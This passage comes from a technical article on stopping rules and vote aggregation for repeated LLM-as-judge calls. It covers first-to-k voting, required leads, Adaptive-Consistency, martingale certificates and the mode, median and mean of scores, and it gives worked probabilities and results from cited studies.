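First-to-k can also stop too early to match a larger vote. If a judge with three labels has returned yes three times and no twice, first-to-3 returns yes, but in a seven-call vote two more noes would make the answer no. First-to-k always agrees with a vote of 2k − 1 calls when one label has at least k of those votes, which will be the case for most items in an ordinary dataset.

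### Where the rule comes from

The statisticians Cacoullos and Sobel proposed this rule in 1966 for finding the most probable of several categories, according to *Truncated Selection Procedures for the Most Probable Event and the Least Probable Event* (Chen, 1992). The rule draws observations one at a time and stops when the count in any category reaches a fixed number M. Ramey and Alam (1978), in *A Bayes Sequential Procedure for Selecting the Most Probable Multinomial Event*, note that the scheme "has been called inverse sampling". Unlike ordinary sampling, it fixes a count in advance and lets the number of draws vary.

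*Selecting the Most Probable Category* (Jin, 2011) compared the first-to-k rule with a fixed sample for three categories, one of them 1.8 times as likely as each of the others. Sampling until a category had eight observations identified the most likely one 78.7% of the time and took 17.3 draws on average. A fixed sample of 20 draws was correct 78.6% of the time. The first-to-k rule used 13% fewer draws, a smaller reduction than for an 80/20 item because the leading category has a probability of only 47%.

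Ramey and Alam measured how far inverse sampling falls short of the best possible stopping rule. They defined loss as a fixed amount per draw plus the gap in probability between the best category and the chosen one. With two categories, every split of probability equally likely beforehand and a loss of 0.01 per draw, the optimal rule had an expected loss 16.5% lower than the best fixed sample and 8.1% lower than the best inverse-sampling rule. Inverse sampling therefore achieved slightly more than half of the possible improvement over a fixed sample.

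The name "first-to-k voting" appears in Meyerson and colleagues' work on the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a million-move puzzle. Their votes chose moves, which have a clear correct answer, unlike most judging tasks. They used GPT-4.1 mini and mainly required the winning move to lead by three votes, a stricter rule than first-to-3. Plain first-to-k voting also solved the puzzle without an error. However, the model made a mistake on only about one move in a thousand, and almost any voting rule works at that error rate. Judges with flip rates of 10% or 20% are a much harder test of a stopping rule.

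### Accuracy and expected calls

Let $p$ be the probability that a call returns the modal label, and $q = 1 - p$ the probability that it returns the other one. First-to-2 returns the modal label if the first two calls both return it, or if they disagree and the third returns it. First-to-2 needs the third call only when the first two disagree. The probability of returning the modal label, $P_2$, and the expected number of calls, $N_2$, are therefore

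$$P_2 = p^2 + 2p^2q, \qquad N_2 = 2 + 2pq$$

At $p = 0.8$ this gives 0.64 + 0.256, or 89.6%, for an average of 2.32 calls.

For first-to-3, the modal label can win by three votes to none, three to one or three to two. The winning vote always comes last. In a three–one win, the single opposing vote can fall in any of the first three places, and in a three–two win, the first four votes can split evenly in six different orders. This gives

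$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^3q + 6p^3q^2$$

A fourth call happens unless the first three agree, which has probability $3pq$. A fifth happens only if the first four split evenly, which has probability $6p^2q^2$. The expected number of calls is therefore

$$N_3 = 3 + 3pq + 6p^2q^2$$

At $p = 0.8$, 52% of runs end after three calls, 33% after four and 15% after five, for an average of 3.63 calls. The modal label wins 3–0 in 51.2% of runs, 3–1 in 30.7% and 3–2 in 12.3%, for a total of 94.2%. The binomial formula for a majority vote over a fixed number of calls, which *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses to explain its voting results, also gives 94.2% for five calls.

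For any k the probability is

$$P_k = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{k-1+j}{j}\, p^k q^j$$

where $j$ is the number of votes for the losing label. Jin credits Cacoullos and Sobel with the version for any number of categories.

| Modal label's probability $p$ | First-to-2 returns it | Average calls | First-to-3 returns it | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | 2.10 | 99.9% | 3.16 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 2.18 | 99.1% | 3.32 |
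| 80% | 89.6% | 2.32 | 94.2% | 3.63 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 2.42 | 83.7% | 3.89 |
| 60% | 64.8% | 2.48 | 68.3% | 4.07 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 2.50 | 50.0% | 4.13 |

The number of calls hardly depends on how contested an item is. First-to-3 takes three calls when the judge never varies and about four when it is evenly split. This makes the total number of calls easy to predict, but the rule makes few extra calls on the items that most need them, fewer than rules that require a lead.

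The term $2pq$ is the chance that two calls on an item disagree, so under first-to-2 the average number of calls per item over a dataset is 2 plus the share of pairs of calls that disagree, which a pilot can measure directly. For Yagubyan's pairs of replies, first-to-2 would have needed between 2.14 and 2.24 calls per comparison.

The final score shows how reliable the label is. For an 80/20 item, a label that won three–none is the modal label 98.5% of the time, and one that won three–one is the modal label 94% of the time. A label that won three–two is the modal label 80% of the time, the same as for a single call, because two of the winner's votes cancel the two opposing votes and leave the evidence of one vote. Anyone publishing first-to-3 labels should therefore include the scores, so that users can treat the three–two items with more caution.

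### Why rerun agreement rises faster than fresh-sample agreement

On an 80/20 item, switching from single calls to first-to-3 voting raises fresh-sample agreement from 68% to 76.5%, close to its ceiling of 80%. Rerun agreement rises from 68% to 89.1%.

The single new call causes most of the remaining mismatches in fresh-sample agreement. About 19 percentage points of the 23.5% mismatch rate come from comparisons where the vote returned the modal label and the new call returned the minority one. Fewer than five points come from votes that returned the minority label, and only this part can fall as k rises.

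When a judgement is rerun, the original label and the new one each come from a first-to-k vote. Each vote has a 5.8% chance of returning the minority label, and the two labels differ when exactly one vote returns it, which happens 10.9% of the time. Raising k makes each vote less likely to return the minority label, so the two labels differ less often.

### Vote shares from stopped runs

Votes from a run that stops on a win exaggerate the agreement between calls, which makes them a poor measure of the judge's confidence. On an item where the judge picks one label 60% of the time and the other 40%, 28% of first-to-3 runs end 3–0 and look unanimous. The winning label's share of the votes averages 77% in first-to-3 runs, compared with 70% in a fixed vote of five calls. Both averages are above 60% because the winner is whichever label happened to get more votes in that run, and stopping early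 widens the gap.

The problem is simplest when the analyst watches only one label. Suppose someone calls the judge until it has returned yes $r$ times, which takes $n$ calls. The obvious estimate of the probability of yes is $r/n$, but Xinjia Chen (2007), in *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means*, warns that its bias can be considerable when $r$ is small. If the true probability is 50% and $r = 3$, the estimate averages 58%. The unbiased alternative is

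$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

The correction leaves out the last call, which had to be a yes because only a yes could end the run. If the third yes comes on the fifth call, the raw share is 60% (3 of 5) and the corrected estimate is 50% (2 of 4).

This formula does not cover runs that end because another label won. Whichever label won, the analyst can leave out the last vote and take the share of yes among the others. None of these earlier votes could have ended the run, so for given final counts they were equally likely to have come in any order. The share of yes among them is therefore the chance that the first vote was yes. Since the first vote is an ordinary draw from the label distribution, this share averages to the true probability of yes over many runs. If the run stopped at the cap without a winner, the analyst keeps the last vote.

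This correction works only for a label chosen before looking at the result. If the analyst applies it to whichever label won, the estimate for a 60/40 item still averages 70%. The corrected estimate is also very imprecise for a single item, since a first-to-3 run leaves only two to four votes after the correction. It is suited to averages over many items, such as the share of all calls that return yes.

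The easiest way to measure instability without bias from the stopping rule is to use only the first k votes on each item. The rule never stops before k votes, so these votes form an ordinary fixed-size sample. With k = 3, the analyst can compare the share of disagreeing pairs among the first three votes with the pilot's figure to check whether the judge has changed during the run.

### Running calls in parallel

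Making calls one at a time is slow. Jin warned that inverse sampling is unrealistic when each inspection takes a long time, and a judge that reasons at length can take a minute or more per call. But a first-to-k vote always needs at least k votes, so the analyst can launch the first k calls together without wasting any. If the leading label then has $a$ votes, at least $k - a$ more are needed, and the analyst can launch that many together too.

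The figures below are for first-to-3 on an 80/20 item when every output is valid. A round is one wait for a set of parallel calls to finish.

| Launch plan | Average calls | Average rounds | Most rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 3.63 | 3.63 | 5 |
| Three together, then one at a time | 3.63 | 1.63 | 3 |
| Three together, then two together | 3.96 | 1.48 | 2 |
| Five together | 5 | 1 | 1 |

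Launching three calls together and then one at a time is the best choice for most labelling work, because it more than halves the waiting time and adds no calls. For a large dataset, the analyst can run each round over all the items at once. With 200 replies at 80/20, the first round would take 600 calls, the second about 96 and the third about 31. Working in rounds also suits the batch services that some providers offer, which return results later at a lower price.

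Li and Li timed their own stopping rule on 16-call votes. It cut the total request time by 26% to 37% when calls ran one after another, but by only 10% to 22% when they ran in batches of four. Sending all 16 at once was faster still, though it used every call.

Parallel calls also create a bias if the analyst counts votes as they arrive, because calls with shorter reasoning finish first. Suppose a judge returns yes on 70% of calls, but the noes need less explanation and always arrive before the yeses. The analyst sets a cap of seven, launches all seven calls together and accepts the first label to collect three votes. The result is no whenever at least three of the seven calls return no, which happens 35% of the time. If the analyst counts the same votes in launch order, the result is no only 16% of the time.

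The remedy is to number the calls when they go out and count the votes in that order. The vote from call 4 is then counted only after calls 1 to 3 have returned or failed. With two labels and five calls, the order makes no difference to a first-to-3 vote, since only one label can reach three. The order matters when there are more labels, when more than 2k − 1 calls are running, or when a program starts a new call each time an old one finishes.

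A short time limit or a tight limit on output length brings the bias back, because both discard the calls that reason for longest. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately discarded responses above 750 tokens, because the error rate rose from about one in a thousand to about one in ten once responses passed roughly 700 tokens. A long response to a simple puzzle move suggests confusion, but a judge may have good reason to write more about a borderline reply. The judges in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* could write at least 128,000 tokens per call, which leaves room for long reasoning.

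When a judge compares two answers, A and B, and the calls alternate which one is shown first, position bias can decide the result. A judge that always picks the answer shown first will produce A, B, A, B, A if the first call starts with A, and first-to-3 will return A. If the first call starts with B, the result will be B. The analyst should therefore choose the starting order at random for each item and treat a three–two result as a possible sign of position bias.

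## Choosing between first-to-k and other stopping rules

First-to-k makes few extra calls on contested items. Other stopping rules distribute their calls differently and offer different guarantees. Some return exactly the label that a longer vote would have returned. Others aim for a required lead or a stated error level, and a few have no guarantee but do well in tests. The guarantees concern the judge's modal label, which may be wrong.

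### Stopping once the result cannot change

Exact locking is Li and Li's name for ending a fixed-size vote as soon as the remaining calls cannot change the winner. With $r$ calls left, the leading label $w$ has won once its vote count $v(w)$ satisfies

$$v(w) - v(a) \ge r$$

for every other label $a$. If $a$ would win a tie with $w$, the lead has to be one vote larger.

Suppose a judge rates how condescending a reply is from 1 to 5, the analyst has planned 16 calls, and ties go to the lower rating. After 11 calls, rating 3 has seven votes, while 4 and 5 have two each. Even if the remaining five calls all returned 4, that rating would only tie with 3 at seven votes, and 3 would win as the lower rating, so the analyst can stop. Waiting until 3 had nine votes, a majority of the 16, would take at least two more calls.

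The analyst has to choose a rule for breaking ties before the first call to the model. Always favouring the lower rating would bias the labels slightly downward, so drawing a random order of priority among the ratings for each item is better.

Exact locking matters mainly with three or more labels, because with two labels and an odd number of calls it is the same rule as first-to-k. It does not assume that calls are independent, so it also works for a panel of different models, whose votes may be related. Invalid outputs use up calls. Li and Li also mention efficient majority-then-stopping (EMS), a method for ending votes among several agents early.

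In public logs of 1,024-call votes, Li and Li found that exact locking would have saved 47% of the calls for Llama-3-70B on GSM8K. It would have saved only 16% for Llama-3-8B on harder mathematics, where the leading answers were closer in votes.

### Requiring a lead

First-to-ahead-by-k voting stops when one label has k more votes than any other. With k = 2 and two labels, a vote can end 2–0, 3–1, 4–2 and so on. Voting continues at 3–2, a score that would end a first-to-3 vote.

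With two labels, the chance of returning the modal label has a simple formula. Let $p$ be the probability that a call returns the modal label and $q = 1 - p$ the probability that it returns the other one. Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the modal label ahead by k. It contains $k + j$ votes for the modal label and $j$ for the other, so its probability is $p^{k+j}q^{j}$. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the other label ahead by k, with probability $p^{j}q^{k+j}$. The original is $(p/q)^k$ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever $j$ is. Since every winning sequence has one mirror image, the modal label is $(p/q)^k$ times as likely to win as to lose, which gives

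$$P = \frac{p^k}{p^k + q^k}$$

The expected number of calls follows from the lead. Each call moves the modal label's lead by $p - q$ on average. The vote ends with a lead of $k$ with probability $P$ and $-k$ with probability $1 - P$, an average of $k(2P - 1)$. Dividing this final lead by the average movement per call gives

$$N = \frac{k(2P-1)}{2p-1}$$

At $p = 0.5$ this becomes 0/0, and the correct value is $k^2$.

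| Modal label's probability $p$ | First-to-3 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% in 3.16 calls | 99.7% in 2.21 calls | over 99.9% in 3.33 calls |
| 90% | 99.1% in 3.32 | 98.8% in 2.44 | 99.9% in 3.74 |
| 80% | 94.2% in 3.63 | 94.1% in 2.94 | 98.5% in 4.85 |
| 70% | 83.7% in 3.89 | 84.5% in 3.45 | 92.7% in 6.41 |
| 60% | 68.3% in 4.07 | 69.2% in 3.85 | 77.1% in 8.14 |
| 50% | 50.0% in 4.13 | 50.0% in 4.00 | 50.0% in 9.00 |

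Stopping at a lead of 2 is about as accurate as first-to-3 and needs fewer calls on average in every row, but the number of calls has no upper limit. On an evenly split item, 6% of voting runs are still undecided after eight calls, and the extra calls are wasted because neither label is more probable.

Capping the number of votes solves this and only slightly lowers the chance of returning the modal label. Suppose the analyst requires a lead of 2 but stops at seven valid votes and returns whichever label is then ahead. On an 80/20 item, this rule returns the modal label 93.7% of the time and takes 2.88 calls on average. With a cap of five, the figures are 92.7% and 2.74 calls. The five-vote version differs from first-to-3 only in accepting 2–0 as final.

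The case for a required lead comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test compares two hypotheses as data arrive. Here, one is that the judge returns yes with probability $p$, and the other is that it returns no with probability $p$. Each yes makes the first hypothesis $p/q$ times as likely relative to the second, and each no has the opposite effect. After $y$ yeses and $n$ noes, the ratio is

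$$\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{y-n}$$

which depends only on the lead. Wald's test stops when the ratio is large enough in either direction, so with two labels it is a first-to-ahead-by-k vote. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer calls on average, which is why Meyerson and colleagues chose a required lead for their million-move puzzle. *ConSol*, a 2025 method, also applies sequential probability ratio testing to language models, to find consistent reasoning paths.

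Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, give the lead needed for an error rate of at most $\delta$:

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}{\log\frac{p}{1-p}} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 5% error rate, the lead must be 2 on a 90/10 item, 3 at 80/20, 4 at 70/30 and 8 at 60/40. A lead of 8 takes an average of 37 calls on a 60/40 item. The analyst does not know $p$ for each item, however, so a single value of k gives different error rates on different items.

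At the puzzle's error rate of one per thousand calls, requiring a lead of 2 would reduce the error rate to about one in a million, which gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution over the million moves. A lead of 3 would reduce the rate to about one in a billion and raise that chance to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues settled most moves within the first three rounds of voting, but one move took 18 rounds. Long votes would be far more common with a judge unless the analyst set a cap.

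With a required lead, the winning margin is the same for every item, so it can't be used to identify contested ones. Anyone publishing such labels should record the number of calls instead. An item decided 5–3, after eight calls, was probably contested, unlike one decided 2–0.

### Stopping at a stated error level

An analyst can set a confidence level instead of k and stop sampling once the votes reach it. The best-known rule of this kind is Adaptive-Consistency, which *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced for reasoning and coding problems.

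The rule uses only the vote counts of the two leading labels, $v_1$ and $v_2$. It asks what share of the votes for these two labels would go to the leader in the long run, and treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. After the votes, the share follows a Beta distribution with parameters $v_1 + 1$ and $v_2 + 1$. Sampling stops when

$$\Pr\left[\operatorname{Beta}(v_1+1,\, v_2+1) > \tfrac{1}{2}\right] \ge 0.95$$

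or when the vote reaches its cap. In practice this is a required lead that grows as opposing votes accumulate. The rule stops at 4–0, 6–1, 8–2, 9–3 or 11–4. An analyst can write these scores in a table before starting and never compute the probability again.

On an 80/20 item with a cap of 16 calls, the rule returns the modal label 99.4% of the time and uses 8.0 calls on average. Stopping once one label leads by 4 returns the modal label 99.6% of the time and uses 6.6 calls on average, but it sets no limit on the number of calls.

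Aggarwal and colleagues ran their tests on 17 datasets with three models that are now long out of date, mostly with a cap of 40 calls. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average number of calls fell from 40 to 10, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. Most calls in a 40-call vote come after the result is clear, so stopping early saves many more calls there than it would in a five-call vote.

The stated 95% is accurate only as an average over items, and only if all splits between the two labels are equally common. Huang and colleagues tested the rule on an artificial distribution with eight answers, the most probable at 50% and the next at 20%. With the threshold at 95%, the rule took 24.6 calls on average and found the most probable answer 99.5% of the time, more often than the threshold required. With the threshold at 70%, it always stopped after one call, because the formula gives a 1–0 score a probability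 of 75%, and it was right about half the time.

#### Why repeated checking inflates error

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time if the analyst fixes the number of calls beforehand and tests once. Testing the votes after every call raises that rate, because each additional test is another chance for a false alarm.

Suppose a judge is equally likely to return yes and no, and the analyst runs a two-sided binomial test after every call, stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. Scores of 6–0, 8–1 and 10–2 are each enough to stop. The analyst will declare a winner within twenty calls 10.7% of the time, compared with 4.1% for a single test after the twentieth call. With no cap on the number of calls, the analyst would eventually declare a winner on every such item.

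Adaptive-Consistency has the same weakness on contested items. If the judge is evenly split, the rule reaches its 95% threshold within 16 calls about 29% of the time. Its average guarantee can still hold, because evenly split items may be rare, but false certainty does the most harm on these items.

#### Guarantees that survive repeated checking

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, solve the problem with the Martingale Majority Certificate, a rule that works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Before each call, they bet at even odds that the next vote will go to the current leader rather than the runner-up. A vote for any other label leaves the stake unchanged. If the leader is no more probable than the runner-up, the game is at best fair, and the stake has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the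 game lasts. The analyst can therefore check the stake after every call, stop when it reaches 20, and keep the error rate to at most 5%.

A second bet compares the leader with the combined votes for all labels below the runner-up, and sampling stops only when both stakes have reached 20. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes the rule as certifying an absolute majority, which is not quite right because the second bet leaves out the runner-up. If the label probabilities for an item are 45%, 40% and 15%, the rule can eventually certify the leading label even though it has no majority.

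If the analyst initially treats all possible advantages for the leader as equally likely, the guarantee requires at least seven unanimous votes for a 5% error rate, compared with four for Adaptive-Consistency. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested their rule on competition mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 10% error rate. The rule used 9.7 calls on average when the cap was 10, and 74.9 when the cap was 100. At the small caps that suit most labelling jobs, it saves almost no calls and often ends without a certificate.

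It can also fail to certify a clear leader when there are many labels. Suppose a judge's five ratings have probabilities of 30%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15%. The first rating is well ahead, but the three ratings below the runner-up total 50%, so the second bet loses money over time.

The stopping rule in *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) compares one label with its closest rival, so that label need not beat all the others combined. It separately checks that no unseen label could be more probable. The analyst must name the label before sampling. The rule suits an audit, where the analyst takes the label from an earlier run and collects fresh votes to confirm that it is the modal label. Choosing the label after looking at the fresh votes would void the guarantee.

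#### Learning from earlier items

Huang and colleagues reduce the number of calls with a Bayesian stopping rule. It starts from answer distributions measured on earlier questions, updates them as votes arrive, and stops when the probability that the leading answer is the model's most frequent one reaches a chosen threshold. The earlier questions matter because a 2–0 score is strong evidence if the model's votes are usually lopsided, but weak evidence if they are often close.

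The exact calculation becomes slow when there are many possible answers. The researchers showed that using only three counts works nearly as well: the leader's votes, the runner-up's votes and all other votes combined. On the artificial distribution with eight answers, when that distribution was known, this version took an average of 12.4 calls at the 95% level, half as many as Adaptive-Consistency. It found the modal answer 96.4% of the time.

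A stopping rule can meet its target for average error and still neglect the hard items. On a set of commonsense questions, GPT-4o mini's first answer matched its most common answer 96.9% of the time. When Huang and colleagues set the target at 95%, their rule stopped after one call on every question, because a single call already met it. The overclaiming judge of Smyth and colleagues had a mean flip rate of 2.3%, so a rule aiming for 95% would also make only one call on every report, including the contested ones that voting was meant to help. The rule would make second calls only if the target were above about 98%.

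### Waiting for a unanimous window

Early-Stopping Self-Consistency (ESC) groups calls into windows, often of four, and stops when all the votes in a window agree. If no window is unanimous before the cap, it returns the most common label overall. It does not calculate an error rate. The rule is easy to program and suits parallel calls, since the analyst can launch a whole window at once.

When a model gives one label 80% of the time and another 20%, a window of four calls is unanimous 41% of the time, and 99.6% of unanimous windows agree on the more common label. With a cap of 16 calls, or four windows, the rule takes about 8.6 calls on average. But on an evenly split item, at least one of the four windows is unanimous by chance 41% of the time.

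The weakness of the window rule is that it ignores earlier votes. Suppose each of the first three windows on the customer-service reply contains three yeses and one no, and the fourth contains four noes. The overall count is 9–7 for yes, but if the rule returns the last window's label, the result is no. Returning the most common label overall avoids this and requires no extra votes.

Other rules use information beyond the vote counts. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) lists one that uses the model's token probabilities, another that uses a trained network to estimate the quality of each reasoning path, and two that share a budget across many questions. Althoubi found that confidence weighting did not beat the plain vote, which is a reason to try the simpler rules first.

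### The rules on the same votes

Li and Li compared several rules by replaying 2,000 stored votes of 16 calls each. The votes came from five small open models, each of which voted twice on each of 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For every rule, the researchers counted how many calls it would have saved and how often its answer differed from that of the full vote.

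| Rule | Setting | Calls saved | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact locking | none | 28.4% | 0 (guaranteed) |
| Majority lock | first to 9 votes | 22.3% | 0 (guaranteed) |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 99% | 25.4% | 0 |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 95% | 40.8% | 0.30% |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 90% | 51.7% | 1.55% |
| ESC | window of 8 | 15.3% | 0 |
| ESC | window of 4 | 37.2% | 0.45% |

Adaptive-Consistency at 95% looks like the best trade-off in the table. It saved 12 percentage points more calls than exact locking, and its answer differed from the 16-call vote in six of 2,000 cases. Those differences are not necessarily errors, because the 16-call vote can itself be wrong. Accuracy was no worse with either Adaptive-Consistency at 95% or ESC with a window of four.

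If a stopping rule has no guarantee, finding no changes in 200 questions does not rule out a true rate of change of up to about 1.8%.

Li and Li also tried stopping when the estimated chance that the remaining calls would change the winner fell below a chosen level. With the level set to 0.5%, this rule saved 55.8% of calls but changed 2.1% of answers, about four times the stated risk. The chance was estimated from the item's own votes, so a few early votes that happened to agree made the result look safer than it was. With a weak starting assumption, the rule stopped after a single call every time and changed 30.7% of answers.

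When a model reasons at length, the share of tokens saved by stopping early can differ from the share of calls saved. Li and Li had Qwen3-14B answer 100 mathematics problems in votes of 32 calls, and counted every token it generated. Exact locking saved 45.1% of the calls but 41.9% of the tokens, because the problems with longer reasoning also took more calls to settle. Adaptive-Consistency at 95% saved 84.5% of the calls and 78.4% of the tokens without changing any answer. Most of these votes were nearly unanimous, which favours any rule that can stop after four calls.

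These results all come from mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and some probably do not carry over to judging. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options, so a label can win with far fewer than nine of 16 votes. This is why exact locking beat the majority lock. With a yes-or-no criterion, the two rules stop within one vote of each other.

A stopping rule's minimum number of calls matters more when the judge's answers rarely change between calls. When every call agrees, stopping at a lead of 2 takes two calls, first-to-3 takes three, Adaptive-Consistency at 95% takes four, and the Martingale Majority Certificate takes seven or more. For a judge like the overclaiming one, these minimums would account for most of the calls.

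### Rules that can refuse to answer

A vote that is still nearly even after many calls is a poor basis for choosing either label. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a third outcome, in which the rule returns a notice that the budget is too small to settle the question instead of an answer.

Budget-Aware Refusal Sampling is a stopping rule that tracks the gap between the vote shares of the two leading answers. Its practical version subtracts two standard errors from the observed gap to get a cautious estimate. If this estimate passes a threshold, the rule waits for a run of identical answers and then returns the most common answer overall. If the estimate is still too low after a set number of calls, the rule checks whether the remaining budget could separate the two answers, and refuses if it could not.

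Liu and colleagues tested this version on 80 questions from each of two mathematics datasets, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a budget of 16 calls.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the full 16-call vote | 88.8% | 73.8% |
| Share of questions BARS answered | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy on the answered questions | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| Average calls, including refused questions | 6.2 | 7.8 |

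The higher accuracy comes from leaving out the harder questions, and with only 80 questions per dataset the differences could be due to chance. The 16-call vote had the right answer for 26 of the 40 refused MATH questions, although the abstract describes them as ones the model is unable to solve. ESC with a window of three answered every MATH question, matched the accuracy of the full vote and used 6.0 calls on average. Refusing therefore makes sense only when a wrong answer is considerably worse than no answer.

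The everyday version has no proven error rate, because its margin of two standard errors is valid for a single check and the rule checks repeatedly. A second version uses wider margins that hold over all checks. With ten possible answers and a gap of 0.6 (an 80/20 item), it needs at least 568 calls before it can answer, which very few labelling projects could afford.

Refusal may suit judging better than mathematics, because a near-even vote may mean that the criterion can be read in more than one way, and a person can settle which reading applies by looking at the item. An analyst can get much the same effect from simpler rules by requiring a lead of 2 or 3 votes, capping the number of votes, and sending any item that reaches the cap without that lead to a reviewer.

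### Which rule to use

For yes-or-no labels, first-to-k is a sound default because it is easy to explain and the maximum number of calls is known in advance. A capped lead of 2 is better when calls are expensive and most items are clear. With three or more labels, exact locking is safest for reproducing an existing fixed-size vote. Rules with strict error guarantees suit small sets of important items, where dozens of calls per item are affordable.

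| Rule | Guarantee | Largest cost per item | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-to-k | With two labels, the same label as a vote of 2k − 1 | 2k − 1 valid votes with two labels | Yes-or-no labels on a predictable budget |
| Exact locking | The same label as the full vote, with any number of labels | The full vote | Shortening an existing vote with three or more labels |
| First-to-ahead-by-k | With two labels, a known error rate if the label distribution is known | Unlimited without a cap | Expensive calls on mostly clear items |
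| Adaptive-Consistency | A stated confidence, on average, if all splits are equally common | The cap | Replacing votes of 16 calls or more |
| Bayesian rule with three counts | A stated confidence, on average, if new items resemble earlier ones | The cap | Repeated jobs with good records of past votes |
| Martingale Majority Certificate | An error rate that holds however often the analyst checks | The cap, possibly with no certificate | A few important items with dozens of calls each |
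| CITE | The same, for one label named beforehand | The cap, possibly with no certificate | Auditing labels from an earlier run |
| ESC | None | The cap | Calls that run in parallel batches |
| BARS, everyday version | None | The budget, possibly with no answer | Items that a person can review after a refusal |

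## Combining votes when labels are scores or allow ties

Counting identical labels treats all disagreements as equally serious. If a judge scores texts from 1 to 5, a call that returns 4 counts against a 5 just as much as a call that returns 1. If five calls rating how condescending a customer-service reply is return 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, the most common score is 1, although three of the five calls returned 3 or more.

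### Mode, median and mean

Now suppose six calls on another reply return 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5.

| Summary | Result | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 5 | The most common exact score |
| Median | 4.5, halfway between the third and fourth votes | The order of the scores |
| Mean | 4.33 | The distances between the scores |

If the other three votes were 1, 1 and 2, the mode would still be 5, but the median would fall to 3.5 and the mean to 3.17.

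With an odd number of votes, the median is 4 or more exactly when most votes are 4 or more, and the same holds for every other point on the scale. With an even number, the two middle votes can differ, as they do here. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested a panel of four judges and reported results for both middle votes, so that the choice between them would not favour any judge. (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026))

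Averaging scores treats every step on the scale as the same size. If three calls to the model score one reply 4, 4 and 4, and three calls score another 3, 3 and 5, the first reply has the higher mean. But if the step from 4 to 5 were three times as large as the others, the second reply would have the higher mean. The first reply has the higher median in both cases.

*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, argues for using the median when scores come from yes-or-no decisions. If three judges vote 1, 1 and 0 on whether a memo meets a requirement, the median is 1, but the mean is 0.67, a value that no judge gave.

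### What first-to-k does with scores

First-to-2 can return either 4 or 5 from the same six votes, depending on their order.

| Order of the votes | First-to-2 | First-to-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 4 after three calls | 5 after six calls |
| 4, 5, 3, 5, 5, 4 | 5 after four calls | 5 after five calls |
| 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 | 5 after two calls | 5 after three calls |

First-to-2 returns 4 in 30% of the possible orders and 5 in the other 70%. First-to-3 always returns 5, because no other score has three votes, but half the orders need all six calls. With a cap of five calls, those orders would end without a winner.

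New calls would add more variation. If the judge's label distribution matched these six votes, first-to-3 would return 5 in 64% of runs, 4 in 29% and 3 in 7%, using 4.7 calls on average. Two runs would return the same score only half the time. Averaging five calls would take about as much compute, and the average would have a standard deviation of 0.33 points, compared with 0.61 for the first-to-3 score.

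### Evidence for averaging

An average score can also be calculated from a single call, because the model assigns a probability to every possible score before the software picks one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used these token probabilities instead of repeated samples. They compared the most probable judgement with the mean, which weights each possible judgement by its probability.

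The tests used pairs of responses from RewardBench and MT-Bench in which people had identified the better one. They covered four judges, with and without reasoning, and three ways of asking: scoring each response alone, scoring both together, or naming the better one. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases, with half credit for a tie.

When responses were scored separately, most of the mean's advantage over the mode came from breaking ties. GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses from 1 to 9 without reasoning, and both responses had the same modal score in 17% of pairs. The mean chose the better response in 72% of those pairs, which adds about 3.7 percentage points to overall accuracy compared with counting each tie as half correct. Overall, the mean was 88.0% accurate and the mode 84.0%, a difference of 4.0 points. Rounding the mean to a whole number reduced its accuracy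 to 85.2%. These results favour the mean for ranking texts, but they provide little evidence about which summary gives the best whole-number label.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit for the agreement between a judge's scores and its direct comparisons. With Llama 3.1 70B, the two conflicted on 23.32% of pairs under ordinary five-point scoring. Asking for a score on a finer scale and taking the probability-weighted mean reduced this to 14.89%.

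Wang, Zhang and Choi found that prompts without reasoning before scoring were more accurate in 30 of the 40 cases where they used the mean for scores. Reasoning concentrated the probability on fewer scores. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate RewardBench scores was 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without.

Once the model has argued for a 7, most of the probability may fall on 7, even if another argument would have led to a 5. Repeated calls can sample many arguments, but the token probabilities after reasoning reflect only the one the model wrote. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test averages over many reasoning runs.

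Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, did average repeated calls. They drew five scores per response on a five-point scale and measured the correlation with human scores. These are the results with a full scoring guide and a reference answer:

| Judge | Greedy decoding | Mode of five | Median of five | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
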